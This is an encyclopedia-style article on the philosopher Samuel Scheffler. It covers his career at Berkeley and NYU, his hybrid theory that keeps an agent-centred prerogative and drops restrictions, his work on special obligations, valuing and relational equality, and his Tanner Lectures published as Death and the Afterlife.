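# Samuel Scheffler: Career, Books and Lectures

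## Harvard, Princeton and the first book, 1969 to 1982

Samuel Scheffler (born 1951) is an American philosopher who writes on morality, politics and the theory of value. He studied at Harvard from 1969 to 1973, received his doctorate from Princeton in 1977, and began teaching at the University of California, Berkeley, that year. In 2008 he moved to New York University (NYU), where he became University Professor, a title NYU gives to selected senior scholars whose work often crosses departments. His first book was *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). He has since published six more, including *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), which grew out of his 2012 Tanner Lectures; *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), which grew out of his 2015 Uehiro Lectures; and *One Life to Lead* (2025).

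Samuel Scheffler grew up around philosophy but didn't intend to take it up. His father, Israel Scheffler, taught philosophy at Harvard and wrote on science, language and education. Samuel told Richard Marshall in an interview that they rarely discussed philosophy, though his father shaped his habits of thought and made him more aware of the subject than most children are. They did argue about politics. In NYU Law's *Introducing Samuel Scheffler*, a profile from shortly before his move to New York, he recalls assuming at first that whatever his father said must be wrong. When his father opposed the Vietnam War, Samuel took the other side. After coming to support the antiwar movement, he complained that his father wasn't far enough to the left.

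Scheffler went to Harvard to study politics. There he took Michael Walzer's Government Department course on political obligation (roughly, whether and why citizens owe obedience to their state). In *Egalitarianism and Consequentialism*, a June 2019 interview with Foisneau and Munoz-Dardé, he said the course eventually made him realise that his questions belonged in the philosophy department. He then enrolled in Roderick Firth's ethics course in that department. In his preface, Scheffler remembers finding utilitarianism, the doctrine that one should always maximise total satisfaction, "thoroughly abhorrent". He felt drawn instead to W. D. Ross, who held that people have a number of separate duties, such as keeping promises, which no single principle underlies. But he didn't believe Ross's claim that we grasp these duties by intuition, and so he wondered how one could defend them. His worries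 about this grew and led to his first book.

In his first year at Princeton, Scheffler took a seminar with Thomas Nagel that determined the topic of his dissertation. Nagel supervised the dissertation, and three decades later the two became colleagues at NYU. T. M. Scanlon, who also taught at Princeton, and Peter Railton both discussed the work with Scheffler at length. Scheffler credits Railton with making him appreciate for the first time how strong a consequentialist view could be.

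Scheffler submitted his dissertation, "Agents and Outcomes", in 1977. Railton and Gilbert Harman then made criticisms so fundamental that he rethought the entire project. He began writing again two years later at Berkeley, where he had his first job. The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit commented on several drafts, and his comments on the penultimate one were almost as long as the draft. The first edition of the resulting book was 133 pages long. The revised edition of 1994 leaves that text unchanged and adds three papers in which Scheffler answers critics. In the dissertation, he had allowed people to favour their own interests only if they harmed nobody in the process. He dropped that condition in the 1982 book, a change that turned out to matter.

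### The hybrid theory

Consequentialism is the view that the right act is always the one that produces the best overall outcome, judged impersonally. The ranking of outcomes is the same whoever does the ranking, so a stranger's broken leg counts for as much as one's own. Utilitarians rank outcomes by the total satisfaction in them. Other consequentialists rank them differently, such as by giving extra weight to people who are badly off, but keep the same account of right action. Philosophers had been declaring utilitarianism dead for years, but Scheffler thinks it survived because it contains one deeply plausible idea, that one may always do what would lead to the best outcome.

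Ordinary morality departs from consequentialism in two ways. It includes an agent-centred prerogative, which permits people to give their own projects and interests more weight than these have from an impersonal standpoint, and so sometimes not to produce the best outcome. For example, someone may spend her savings on learning the cello even though the money would do more good elsewhere. Ordinary morality also includes agent-centred restrictions, which prohibit certain acts, such as killing an innocent person, even when they would produce the best outcome. Most opponents of consequentialism accept both. Scheffler's "hybrid" theory keeps the prerogative and drops the restrictions, so people may always do what is best overall but don't always have to. He knew of no earlier discussion of such a view.

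The case for the prerogative starts from Bernard Williams's objection that utilitarianism attacks people's integrity, because it requires a person to drop the project he has built his life around whenever other people's actions mean that dropping it would produce the best overall outcome. Scheffler thinks this objection, as stated, applies to almost any moral view, since almost all of them require people to give up their projects if things get bad enough. Consequentialism is distinctive in demanding strict proportion. It allows people to attend to what they care about exactly as much as doing so is worth from the impersonal standpoint. But people don't care about things in that way. A father's concern for his daughter, for example, isn't his share of a concern for children generally.

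A consequentialist can reply that he already takes this into account, because he counts the pain of abandoning a project as a harm and aims for as many people as possible to carry out their plans. Scheffler calls this the maximization strategy and grants that it is a rational response to the fact that people have their own points of view. The prerogative follows what he calls the liberation strategy, which holds that since people don't naturally act from the impersonal standpoint, an acceptable morality frees them from always having to justify their actions from it. He claims that each strategy is a rational response to the same fact, given different ideas of why the fact matters, but not that liberation is better. He thinks the choice may come down to one's ultimate moral attitudes.

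Shelly Kagan objected even to this in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?* (1984), a review essay. He can see why people's attachment to their projects should change our account of what is good for them, but not why it should excuse them from promoting the overall good. He argues that the liberation strategy amounts to saying that people needn't promote the overall good because they mostly don't, and that this reasoning would support egoism too. The objection seems fair. Scheffler's central claim is that the prerogative has a rationale and the restrictions don't, and this contrast is worth less if the prerogative's rationale is mostly a description of how people are. Kagan suggests repairs, for example that a general duty to promote the good wouldn't motivate people in the way a genuine moral requirement must, but he isn't sure that any of them works.

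### The multiplier

Scheffler rejects the crudest account of how far the permission goes, a protected zone that lets people do whatever they like half the time if they serve the overall good the other half. This would split each person into a perfect consequentialist and a perfect egoist, and would allow the egoist to torture people.

Instead, each agent may give "a certain proportionately greater weight to his own interests" than to other people's. He may promote an outcome that is not the best, as long as no available alternative is better by more than a specified multiple of the sacrifice he would have to make to bring it about. If none of the lesser outcomes meets this condition, he must do what is best.

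In the 1994 edition, Scheffler restates the rule with a multiplier, M. An agent may always do the best act open to her. She may instead do what she prefers, unless others would lose more from her not doing some better act than M times what she would lose by doing it. For example, suppose M is 5 and she would lose 10 by doing the best act. She may decline if others would lose 40 as a result, because 40 is less than 5 × 10 = 50, but she must do it if they would lose 60. A consequentialist would require the act in both cases, and an egoist would require it in neither.

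The two wordings aren't quite equivalent. The 1982 wording compares her sacrifice with how much worse the outcome is overall, which is the loss to others minus the 10 she keeps. The outcome is therefore 30 worse when others lose 40, and 50 worse when they lose 60. Since 50 is exactly five times 10, this wording, on what looks like its most natural reading, permits her to keep the 10 in both cases. Kagan called the passage garbled and rewrote it in terms of the loss to others, the form Scheffler later used. The difference matters little. Scheffler calls the mathematical precision wholly artificial, and he leaves open how large M should be and whether some sacrifices are too great for morality ever to demand.

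### One killing to prevent five

Scheffler looks for the same kind of rationale for agent-centred restrictions and can't find one. In his schematic test case, an agent can harm an innocent person. If she refuses, five other agents will each do the same harm to a different, equally innocent person, and her choice has no other morally important consequences. Anyone who believes in agent-centred restrictions thinks she must refuse in at least some cases like this. Many of them relent as the numbers rise, and might permit one killing to prevent twenty but not to prevent three. Scheffler grants that this view is intuitively appealing, but finds it hard to explain why she must refuse.

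Scheffler argues that the badness of killing cannot justify her refusal, because refusing leads to five killings instead of one. Robert Nozick, who had raised the puzzle himself, answered that individuals are ends and not merely means, so nobody may use them for other people's purposes without their consent. But if she refuses, five other agents will violate five people who are ends just as much. Whether the badness lies in what happens to the victim, in what the killer does or in the relation between them, refusing leads to five times as much of it. Saying that the duty not to harm is stronger than the duty to prevent harm only restates the conclusion. The argument for the prerogative does not justify the prohibition either. The prerogative is meant to free people from the impersonal standpoint, but a rule against killing the one gives no freedom to someone who wants, from her own point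 of view, to save as many of the six as she can.

Philippa Foot tried to remove the puzzle by objecting to the phrase "better state of affairs". She argued that where justice forbids an act, it makes no clear sense to apply the phrase to the outcome that contains the act, so defenders of restrictions aren't telling anyone to prefer the worse. Scheffler replied in a 1985 paper, which he reprinted in the revised edition, that the puzzle survives without the phrase. It arises for anyone who counts violations and thinks it morally preferable that none happen. He traced the paradox to the everyday idea that if a goal is desirable and one option is certain to achieve it better than another, it is rational, other things being equal, to take that option. Egoists avoid this difficulty because they don't claim that other people's success is desirable. Defenders of restrictions hold that killings are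 objectionable whoever commits them, yet they forbid an act that would reduce the number of killings. Scheffler leaves open whether they could show that restrictions fit this idea of rationality, or that the idea has limits. He ends the book by admitting that an adequate rationale for restrictions "still eludes us", but he doesn't claim that none exists.

Jonathan Bennett (1989), in *Two Departures from Consequentialism*, agreed with both of Scheffler's verdicts but thought the plan of the book was an illusion. He argued that a permission to follow one's own wants and a ban on killing have nothing in common that the word "agent-centred" could describe. The ban applies even when killing one person would save several from an accident and no other killer is involved. Scheffler's answer is that the ban also applies when killing one person would prevent others from killing more, and in those cases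 "do not kill" differs from "minimise killings" only if one mentions who does the killing.

### Kagan's rich uncle

Kagan identified an obvious weakness in a theory that has a prerogative but no restrictions. The multiplier, M, compares the sizes of losses without distinguishing between losses the agent causes and losses the agent merely fails to prevent. Most people believe that one need not pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. But any M large enough to permit keeping the money will also, it seems, permit killing one's rich uncle to inherit $10,000. If M is small enough to rule out the murder, everyone must pay the $10,000 to save a stranger. Ordinary morality avoids this problem by prohibiting the killing outright, but Scheffler can't justify that prohibition.

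Scheffler replied in "Prerogatives Without Restrictions", a 1992 paper that he revised for the 1994 edition. He starts with what the agent would lose. Giving up $10,000 that one already has is a loss, but forgoing $10,000 that one could get only by murder is hardly a loss, because the murder would also bring horror, shame, perhaps prison, and damage to one's capacity to live a fulfilling life. So the same M can permit keeping the money and forbid killing for it. This works for most people, but it makes the uncle's safety depend on how badly murder would go for the murderer. Scheffler himself notes that the theory then seems to reward the psychopath, who has no qualms to count. He answers that not all the penalties are psychological, and that killing isn't good for a person merely because he doesn't mind it. That may be true, but the harm to the murderer is still an odd way to explain what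 is wrong with murder.

He also considers the losses to everyone else. A world where people routinely killed for gain would be catastrophic, which is worse than the familiar harm that results when most people don't spend heavily on saving strangers. But no single murder has those consequences, and the multiplier applies to acts one at a time. The point would help only if one weighed rules instead of acts, and Scheffler admits that someone would need to explain how to do that.

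His boldest move is to restore the condition from 1977 that he had dropped. People may favour themselves, but not by harming others. They may still do harm when that produces the best outcome available. This protects the uncle but still permits killing one person to prevent five killings. Scheffler had abandoned the condition because he came to think that any reason for it would also be a reason for full restrictions. If harming someone for one's own ends is worse than letting the same harm happen, then harming should be worse in general. By 1992 he no longer found this argument conclusive. Prohibitions on harming are easier to teach and obey than requirements to prevent harm, and they fit our natural ideas about who is responsible for what. These considerations could help determine which less-than-best acts to allow, without giving any reason to forbid an act that is best overall.

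Scheffler claims only that reasons of this sort could exist, which is enough to show that the amended theory is consistent. He also concedes that the amendment's intuitive appeal doesn't justify it, since he had refused to let intuitive appeal justify restrictions. So unless one of those reasons holds up, the hybrid theory's own ban on harming remains unexplained. This problem is of the same kind as the one he finds in common-sense morality, but it is smaller, because there is nothing paradoxical about forbidding harms that also make things worse overall. In his 1993 preface, he puts less weight on the hybrid theory as a moral outlook than on two challenges it helps to frame. Believers in common-sense morality must explain restrictions or show that they need no explanation. Consequentialists must explain why morality should be purely impersonal when at least one departure from that has a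 rationale no worse than their own.

In a 2019 interview, Scheffler told Foisneau and Munoz-Dardé that his attitude to consequentialism had not fundamentally changed over the years. His instincts had always been strongly anti-consequentialist, and he had wanted to find out how far one could resist a view whose power he felt. Someone reading the book quickly might miss this and think him half converted. He now held his convictions more firmly, and said they were so entrenched that nothing would dislodge them. If he couldn't answer the consequentialist's questions, he would keep the same views, though he would "really like to be able to answer the questions". The conviction that he told Marshall was enough to make consequentialism untenable is about reasons of partiality, which come from one's own relationships, projects and group memberships. He thinks these reasons bear directly on right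 and wrong, while for consequentialists they matter only so far as acting on them maximises value. When he wrote the book, in his twenties, he wanted a big systematic answer to a big systematic theory, but over the years he became attracted to smaller and smaller questions.

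## Berkeley and the move to New York University

Scheffler taught at Berkeley for thirty-one years. He worked only in the philosophy department until 1997, then split his time between it and the law school's Jurisprudence and Social Policy Program, which brings philosophy, history and the social sciences to the study of law. He and Eric Rakowski taught the program's Workshop in Law, Philosophy and Political Theory, where visiting scholars presented papers and Scheffler summarised them. According to Rakowski, the visitors routinely asked for a copy of the summary because it tended to improve on the paper's argument. Scheffler told NYU Law that the workshop was "a shameless ripoff" of a colloquium that Ronald Dworkin and Thomas Nagel ran at NYU. Jeremy Waldron had joined them by the time Scheffler presented a paper at the colloquium, and Scheffler joked to the audience that he was glad because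 Dworkin and Nagel hadn't been much of a challenge.

He also chaired the philosophy department, headed its personnel, admissions and placement committees, and served as an acting vice provost, though NYU Law gives no years for these posts. By April 2007 he was the Class of 1941 World War II Memorial Professor of Philosophy and Law, according to the Baker Institute's *Ethics, Politics, and Society Lecture Series* (2007). It is unclear when Berkeley appointed him to that chair. His doctoral students included Agnes Callard, who went on to teach at the University of Chicago and write about how people come to value new things.

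### What people owe their own

Much of Scheffler's writing from these years concerns how morality can count everyone equally, as it seems to, when most people think they owe more to their own children, friends and compatriots than to strangers. The prerogative in his first book permits a mother to help her son with his homework when she could do more good by tutoring other children, but it doesn't explain why she would wrong him by ignoring him. In "Morality and Reasonable Partiality", a paper he read at NYU before he moved there, Scheffler argued that up to a point people are "not merely permitted but obligated" to put those close to them first.

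His second book, *Human Morality* (1992), is about how much morality demands and how far its demands conflict with self-interest. Scheffler defends the moderate view that no part of life is exempt from moral assessment, but that in favourable conditions morality leaves people free, within broad limits, to live as they like. He accepts that morality and self-interest sometimes conflict, but thinks that how often they do depends partly on how a society arranges its institutions. For example, an engineer who would lose her job for reporting a dangerous fault faces a conflict that a good whistleblower law would largely remove.

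Scheffler told Marshall that whether impartial morality is credible depends on what "impartial" means. Nobody could take it seriously if it meant that parents should never give their own children more attention than other children. But a morality that gives all parents special duties to their own children is also impartial, because it assigns the same duty to every parent. The fact that some parents will neglect that duty is no objection to it. The harder question is about morality's authority. If someone could live decently only by giving up the chance of a good life, it is not obvious what she would have most reason to do.

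Philosophers call duties to particular people special obligations. Scheffler discussed them in "Families, Nations, and Strangers", which Philosophie.ch lists as the University of Kansas's Lindley Lecture for 1994, and in other essays that he republished in *Boundaries and Allegiances* (2001). He considers two objections to them. The voluntarist objection is that obligations are burdens that nobody should have to bear without agreeing to them, and people don't choose their brothers, for instance. The distributive objection is that special obligations can disadvantage outsiders. If citizens of a rich country owe more to each other than to foreigners, people who are already well off have extra claims on each other's help, and the poor have weaker claims on those best able to help them. Consent answers only the first objection, because two millionaires who freely promise to put each other first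 don't help anyone else by doing so and may leave them worse off.

Scheffler thinks a relationship can be a source of obligations, whether or not one chose it, if one has good reason to value it for its own sake. He thinks the distributive objection exposes a real conflict between loyalty and equality, both of which people have good reason to care about, but doesn't refute his view. That seems right, though it gives the citizen of the rich country little guidance on how to divide her money.

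### Valuing

In defending this view, Scheffler made claims about what it is to value a relationship, and he wanted to understand exactly what those claims meant. In "Valuing", an essay in *Equality and Tradition* (2010), he argued that to value a thing is to believe that it is valuable, to be emotionally vulnerable to what happens to it, and to treat facts about it as reasons for action. These reasons are pro tanto, meaning that they count for something but other reasons can outweigh them.

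On Scheffler's account, if Ruth values her friendship with Daniel, she believes the friendship is good, worries when he is ill, and is hurt if he stops returning her calls. When he needs a lift home from hospital, she sees this as a reason to cancel her plans, though she doesn't see the same reason in the case of every patient who needs a lift. Believing that something is valuable isn't enough for valuing it. Ruth may believe that chess is a valuable pursuit without valuing it herself, if she has no interest in playing or following it. Desire isn't enough either, since a smoker can badly want a cigarette while thinking that smoking has no value. Scheffler hasn't tried to say what makes a thing actually valuable, and his account is compatible with many views about that.

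The account makes reasons of partiality hard to avoid. If Ruth thought she had no more reason to help Daniel than to help anyone else, she wouldn't be valuing the friendship. So anyone who values particular people will think she has such reasons. She could be wrong, since a loyal gangster also treats his boss's troubles as reasons to act. Scheffler therefore limits his claim that people really have these reasons to relationships that are in fact valuable.

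A consequentialist can accept almost all of this. He can say that the world goes better if people have friends, that having friends involves seeing their needs in this way, and that an act is still right only if it produces the best outcome. Scheffler answers that morality is addressed "from the outset" to creatures who value things and form attachments, and isn't a set of rules first settled without considering families and friends and then adjusted to accommodate them. This states the disagreement more than it resolves it, because the consequentialist wants to know why the reasons Ruth has as a friend should help determine what is right. But his position also has a difficulty, since he must say that Ruth is wrong about why she ought to fetch Daniel from hospital, or at least that her own explanation isn't the fundamental one.

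The account also bears on the puzzle about killing one person to prevent five killings. Special obligations raise the same puzzle. Few people think a mother should neglect her son even if this would cause two other mothers to stop neglecting theirs. The account suggests that this is because she values her relationship with her son, which is different from wanting there to be as many good mothers as possible. It is much less clear that this would help explain the ban on killing, because the victim may be a stranger with whom the agent has no relationship to value.

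### Equality as a relation

Scheffler told Foisneau and Munoz-Dardé that he began writing about equality out of frustration. In the 1980s and 1990s, political philosophers filled the journals with debates about what egalitarians should distribute equally, such as welfare or resources, while American society was becoming less equal by every measure. Scheffler thinks equality is first an ideal of how people relate to each other, and that questions of distribution are "downstream from that". He didn't think the value of equality lay in having something to distribute equally.

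Scheffler says he was following Elizabeth Anderson on this idea. Her 1999 article "What Is the Point of Equality?" introduced the term "luck egalitarianism" for the family of views that both of them oppose. Luck egalitarians hold that inequalities are objectionable if they come from unchosen circumstances and acceptable if they come from voluntary choices. In Scheffler's view, Anderson was reminding philosophers of what many of their predecessors, and many people who cared about equality, had thought all along.

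Scheffler also thinks distribution matters. He describes economic inequality in the United States as "sickening" and wants much less of it, but he complains that his colleagues rarely asked why it is bad. Larry Temkin, for example, held that it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others through no fault of their own. Scheffler finds this plausible but doesn't accept it as a basic truth that needs no explanation. He thinks we care about equality because we care about how people live together.

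The view that equality is about relations between people works well for a tycoon who can buy politicians or a servant who dares not contradict her employer, but less well for people who never interact. Suppose the inhabitants of one island live to 80 and those of another to 40, and neither group knows the other exists. Temkin can say that the inequality is itself bad. Someone who thinks equality is about relations must say either that the short lives are bad for some other reason or that this isn't a problem of equality. That might be a reasonable position, but it does differ from Temkin's.

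Scheffler rejects both claims of luck egalitarianism, that inequalities from unchosen causes are always objectionable and that inequalities from choice are always acceptable. A singer with an exceptional voice, for instance, may draw bigger crowds than her rivals without giving them grounds for complaint. Anderson's best-known example against the second claim is an uninsured driver who negligently causes a crash, and whom paramedics leave to die because he was at fault. She argued that the version of luck egalitarianism defended by Eric Rakowski, Scheffler's partner in the Berkeley workshop, would count this as just.

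Scheffler also has a political worry about luck egalitarianism. Most luck egalitarians were on the left and wanted to show conservatives that the left could take responsibility seriously. The Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen praised Dworkin for taking over "the most powerful idea in the arsenal of the anti-egalitarian Right", that of choice and responsibility. Scheffler thinks that luck egalitarians inadvertently took over the right's moralising about the poor along with that idea. Cohen, who accepted the luck egalitarian label, is a partial exception, because he was happy to consider the possibility that nobody ever makes a truly voluntary choice. In that case no inequality would be just, and there would be nobody to moralise about. But Cohen didn't commit himself to that claim, and luck egalitarianism avoids Scheffler's worry in this way only if the claim is true.

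### Cohen and the basic structure

Scheffler and Cohen also disagreed about John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) suggests a way to reconcile justice with personal loyalties. Rawls held that principles of justice apply to the basic structure of society, meaning its major political, social and economic institutions. Individuals have a duty to support just institutions, but if their institutions are just, they may otherwise follow the other values that apply to them, including those of family and friendship, without qualms.

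Scheffler finds two divisions of labour in this. Rawls has separate principles for individuals and institutions, unlike utilitarians, who apply a single principle to both. He also gives institutions a task that individuals can't perform, unlike libertarians, who think that a society is just if individuals deal fairly with each other. Even if every bargain is fair, the effects of millions of them accumulate until some people can no longer bargain on fair terms. No individual has the information to notice this in time, or the power to correct it, however conscientious she is.

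Cohen thought that Rawls could not justify applying justice only to the basic structure, however he defined it. If the basic structure includes only coercive institutions, such as the legal system, the restriction looks arbitrary, because unenforced patterns of behaviour, such as customs about which parent stays at home, can affect people's lives just as much. If it includes such patterns, there is no longer a clear distinction between institutions and individual conduct, and so no reason to apply justice only to institutions.

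Scheffler agrees that Rawls was unclear about this but denies that the dilemma is damaging. He says the fact that some institutions are coercive is at least an initial reason to single them out. This is a weak reply by itself, since Cohen's point was that coercion isn't the only thing with serious effects. Scheffler's better reply is that a basic structure that included important customs still wouldn't include everything individuals do, so the distinction between the structure and individual conduct would survive. But the more of family life one counts as part of the structure, the less of it people can conduct without asking whether it is just, and freedom from that question was much of the attraction of Rawls's view.

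### Culture and tradition

People are also loyal to nations, religions and ways of life, and Scheffler doesn't think these loyalties all give reasons of the same kind. He told Marshall that "culture" only describes what some group of people accepts. Widespread gun ownership is part of American culture, but this gives him, as an American, no reason to own a gun. Americans who believe in gun ownership usually appeal to the value of freedom rather than to their culture, which they praise for recognising that value. Someone who opposes abortion on religious grounds, by contrast, treats religion itself as an authority. Liberals first worried about how people of different religions could live together, and Scheffler concludes that they will be mistaken if they treat cultural diversity as the same kind of problem, because it matters for different reasons.

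Scheffler distinguishes tradition from culture. In "The Normativity of Tradition", he argues that an enterprise people have carried on together over generations can give its adherents reasons beyond those that come from the values it stands for. A member of a two-hundred-year-old village choir, for example, might have a reason to keep it going that she wouldn't have for a new choir that sang just as well. The contrast with culture may not be sharp in practice, because people who defend a custom as part of their culture often mean that their grandparents and great-grandparents kept it up, and on Scheffler's view that could be a good reason.

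### New York

Brian Leiter (2007), who runs a blog about the philosophy profession, reported in February 2007 that Scheffler had accepted a senior offer from NYU and would join its faculty in fall 2008. Leiter called this Berkeley's second major senior loss in a year, after Alan Code, a specialist in ancient philosophy, accepted an offer from Rutgers. Scheffler said he had loved Berkeley, but that the central figures in law and philosophy were at NYU. He named Dworkin, Nagel, Waldron and Liam Murphy, and said anybody with his interests would need a very good reason not to join them. He had already spent a spring in residence there, when he brought the law and philosophy faculties together to raise the profile of their courses and research.

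NYU made Scheffler a University Professor in 2008, the year he arrived, according to NYU's *University Professors*. The title is an award for exceptional breadth, not an administrative post. He is also Professor of Philosophy and Law.

Most of Scheffler's honours that can be dated came before the move. The London Review of Books' *Samuel Scheffler* records that he was a visiting fellow of All Souls College, Oxford, in the earlier part of 1990. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected him a fellow in 2004. Leiter's *New Philosophy Fellows of the American Academy of Arts & Sciences Announced* also lists Peter Railton, whose criticisms had made Scheffler rethink his dissertation, among that year's philosophers. Scheffler has held fellowships from the Guggenheim Foundation and the National Endowment for the Humanities. He is a foreign member of the Norwegian Academy of Science and Letters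 and a member of the separate Royal Norwegian Society of Sciences and Letters. The biography in *Evelyn Barker Memorial Lecture with Samuel Scheffler* (2025), from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, lists these last four honours without dates, and the years remain unclear.

In 2024, Scheffler and Murphy convened the NYU colloquium that Scheffler had earlier copied, with Anderson among the speakers. They convened it again in 2025, as NYU Law's *Fall 2025 Colloquium Schedule* (2025) shows. Murphy's co-convener for fall 2026 was Sophia Moreau. In June 2026, the PhilPeople directory's *New York University Department of Philosophy* page still listed Scheffler among the department's faculty.

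## The 2012 Tanner Lectures and Death and the Afterlife

Scheffler returned to Berkeley from 13 to 15 March 2012 to give the Tanner Lectures on Human Values, a series that nine universities share. He gave two lectures under the title "The Afterlife" and discussed them in a seminar on the third day. The commentators were Harry Frankfurt, known for his work on free will and on what people care about; Susan Wolf, who writes on meaning in life; and Seana Shiffrin, who teaches philosophy and law at UCLA. According to NYU Law (2012), his first lecture was called "How People Who Don't Yet Exist Matter More to Us Than People Who Do", a fair summary of his thesis.

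Oxford University Press published the lectures in 2013 as *Death and the Afterlife*. Niko Kolodny, a Berkeley philosopher who had commented on Scheffler's drafts, edited the book, which includes commentaries, including his own, and Scheffler's replies. It also contains a third lecture, "Fear, Death, and Confidence", which Scheffler's acknowledgements say he wrote for a University of Chicago conference on Bernard Williams in October 2011. A German edition, *Der Tod und das Leben danach*, appeared in 2015.

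In *The Afterlife* (2012), the text of the Berkeley lectures, Scheffler admits that the title is a tease, since he doesn't believe that anyone survives death. He uses "collective afterlife" to mean the continued life of other human beings after one's own death. Most people take this for granted, and he asks how much else in their lives depends on it.

### Thirty days after your death

Scheffler asks his listeners to suppose that they will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die, and to consider how knowing this would affect the rest of their lives. He thinks most people would feel what he calls, with deliberate understatement, profound dismay, and he uses their reactions to identify three features of what people value.

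Few people would say that the asteroid doesn't matter because they will be dead when it hits. So people care about things other than their own experiences, which Scheffler calls the nonexperientialist side of valuing. Their dismay is itself an experience, but they would have nothing to be dismayed about if the asteroid didn't matter to them.

Scheffler also thinks that few people would weigh the end of love and friendship against the end of torture and genocide to decide whether to welcome the asteroid. He takes this to show that their values are partly nonconsequentialist. This inference is weaker, because people seldom calculate before something horrifies them, and a consequentialist can say that they are jumping to the conclusion that the losses are greater. Scheffler mentions this reply in a note and finds it implausible, but doesn't argue against it.

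The remaining feature is conservatism, meaning that people who value something normally want it to last, which is partly why they write wills and keep up traditions. They also like to think that they will still have a place among the living, who will miss and remember them. This makes the future "more like a party one had to leave early" than a gathering of strangers. The asteroid would defeat all these hopes.

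Knowing about the asteroid would also change what seems worth doing now. Scheffler's main example is the search for a cure for cancer. A cure may be a long way off, so the asteroid makes it much less likely that anyone will find one. The value of a cure also lies in helping large numbers of people over a long time, so even one found tomorrow would do little good. Either condition is enough to put a project at risk. A new railway might open next year and still meet the second, because railways are built for long-term use. Much of science, political activism and environmental protection meets at least one of these conditions. Scheffler is less sure about novels, history and theoretical physics, but he thinks people would be less keen to have children.

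Scheffler argues that this shows more than people giving up on goals they can't reach. He finds it surprising that they don't give up on some goals they won't live to see achieved. Cancer researchers, for example, work cheerfully towards a cure that they expect to come after their own deaths. They would find the work pointless if they expected everyone else to die soon after them, even though the prospect of their own deaths doesn't make it seem so.

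### A world without births

The asteroid kills everyone's children and friends, and horror at that could explain most of the dismay. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), set in 2021, more than twenty-five years after the last recorded birth. Everyone is infertile, and humanity is dying out. Nobody has to die early and there are no identifiable victims, only people who will never exist, so grief for particular people no longer explains the reaction. Attachment to particular nations and traditions still could explain some of it, since these would die out too.

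James imagines apathy spreading even to pleasures that have nothing to do with the future. In the novel, the British government opens "national porn shops" to keep up interest in sex. Scheffler needs only the more general claim he calls the afterlife conjecture, that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to pursue them and become emotionally detached from them. Each of these changes weakens one of the elements of valuing that he had set out at Berkeley. He suggests that people may think of a good life as one with a place in a chain of generations, so that even reading a novel or eating an excellent meal might mean less to the last generation.

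Scheffler then compares the infertile world with our own. Everyone now alive will die before long in our world too, but people don't regard this as a catastrophe. The infertile world differs only in that no new people are born, yet people would regard that as a catastrophe. He concludes that, in certain respects, it matters more to us that people we don't know will come into existence than that we and the people we love will survive. He mainly means that we could not go on finding our lives worthwhile without those future people, whereas we do find them worthwhile knowing that we and the people we love will die.

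Scheffler doubts that people would be calmer about extinction if they had grown up knowing they were the last generation, though one could say that people are calm about their own deaths only because they have always expected to die. People who always knew might simply lack confidence in their activities from the start. He grants that the reaction to extinction is partly explained by the youngest having nobody to look after them in old age, but finds it incredible that people would be calm if someone provided them with "preprogrammed caregiver robots".

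Scheffler denies that he has discovered hidden reserves of altruism. He mostly claims that we depend on future people, not that we are eager to make sacrifices for them. He says he would rather die sooner and have humanity survive than live longer as the only person left on earth, but mainly because he sees little value in living alone. Kolodny suggested a better test, in which the longer life lasts to a ripe old age and humanity ends exactly when you die. Anyone who would still choose to die sooner isn't doing so to avoid solitude. Scheffler reports this version in a note without saying what he would choose.

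### Would people be right to despair?

So far this is only a claim about how people would react, and their despair might be a mistake. Scheffler thinks we wouldn't regard it as one. Suppose a powerful being offered either to restore humanity's future or to give everyone a drug that made them falsely believe in it. Few people would think the two offers equally good. So we seem to assume that the value of what we do depends on humanity actually having a future, not just on our believing that it has one. Scheffler thinks this assumption is true of cancer research, but is less certain about, say, research on Bulgarian military history. He thinks relief from severe pain would matter whether or not humanity had a future, and he expects friendship would keep much of its importance.

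Wolf thought people would, or at least should, recover. The news would disorient them at first, but she saw no good reason why they shouldn't eventually "snap out of it". They could still create beautiful things, gain wisdom and look after each other. John Cottingham, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, found her critique the most interesting because it shifts attention from how people would react to how they should.

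Scheffler has since answered critics who think that only the second question is philosophically interesting. He told Marshall that we learn nothing new from a widower who can't see the point of anything, because we already knew that people love their wives. We would learn something from despair about extinction, because most people don't realise how much humanity's future matters to them. This is a good reason to care about the psychology, but it doesn't answer Wolf's claim that the despair would be unjustified. Scheffler's only reply to that claim was that he thinks the reactions would be justified in a wide range of cases, and that he was developing the argument in his work on future generations.

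Frankfurt thought Scheffler had underestimated how much people value for its own sake. Painting a marvellous picture or writing a string quartet can be enormously satisfying, even if nobody will admire it for long. Roman Altshuler defends Scheffler in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife* by distinguishing between valuing philosophy and valuing the work of producing more of it. He imagines Frankfurt alone on an island with a quill and a scroll, certain that the sea will swallow the island shortly after his death, and doubts that Frankfurt would bother to write a reply to Scheffler. But the island also takes away Frankfurt's contemporaries, which Scheffler's asteroid doesn't do. Altshuler sees this problem and suggests that artists want lasting approval because only that would show their work isn't a fad. That may be true of some artists, but a quartet that four friends enjoy playing for thirty years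 seems worth writing.

Shiffrin largely agreed with Scheffler but explained the dismay differently. According to the reading notes *Kolodny, Niko – That I Should Die and Others Live* (2014), she argues that people don't need everything they value to last, since some valuable things ought to end and values change from one generation to the next. She thinks doomsday is so dispiriting because valuable things would end for no reason or for bad reasons, and the whole practice of valuing things and acting on reasons would end with them. She would therefore be much less troubled by human extinction if another rational species followed and appreciated what we had valued and why.

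Scheffler considers such a species in a note to the lectures. He thinks it might be some consolation, but doubts that it would seem as good as human survival, because people might not feel they had a place in its world. In his replies he also concedes that human survival might not be enough. Lerner (2015), reviewing *Death and the Afterlife*, quotes him saying that matters might be different if our successors were "thoroughly and irredeemably depraved". This seems to bring him closer to Shiffrin, because it means that we are sustained partly by the prospect of people continuing to value things in ways we can recognise.

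### Strangers and loved ones

Wolf and Frankfurt objected to Scheffler's claim that our reactions reveal the limits of our egoism. They argued that if the end of humanity would ruin my life, I have a selfish reason to hope it doesn't happen. Scheffler replied that the word "egoism" matters little, and that it would still be remarkable if strangers who don't yet exist mattered to us in this way. Mark Johnston, in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, accepts the reply but points out that this kind of selfish reason might extend only a few generations ahead, giving nobody a reason to worry about later disasters.

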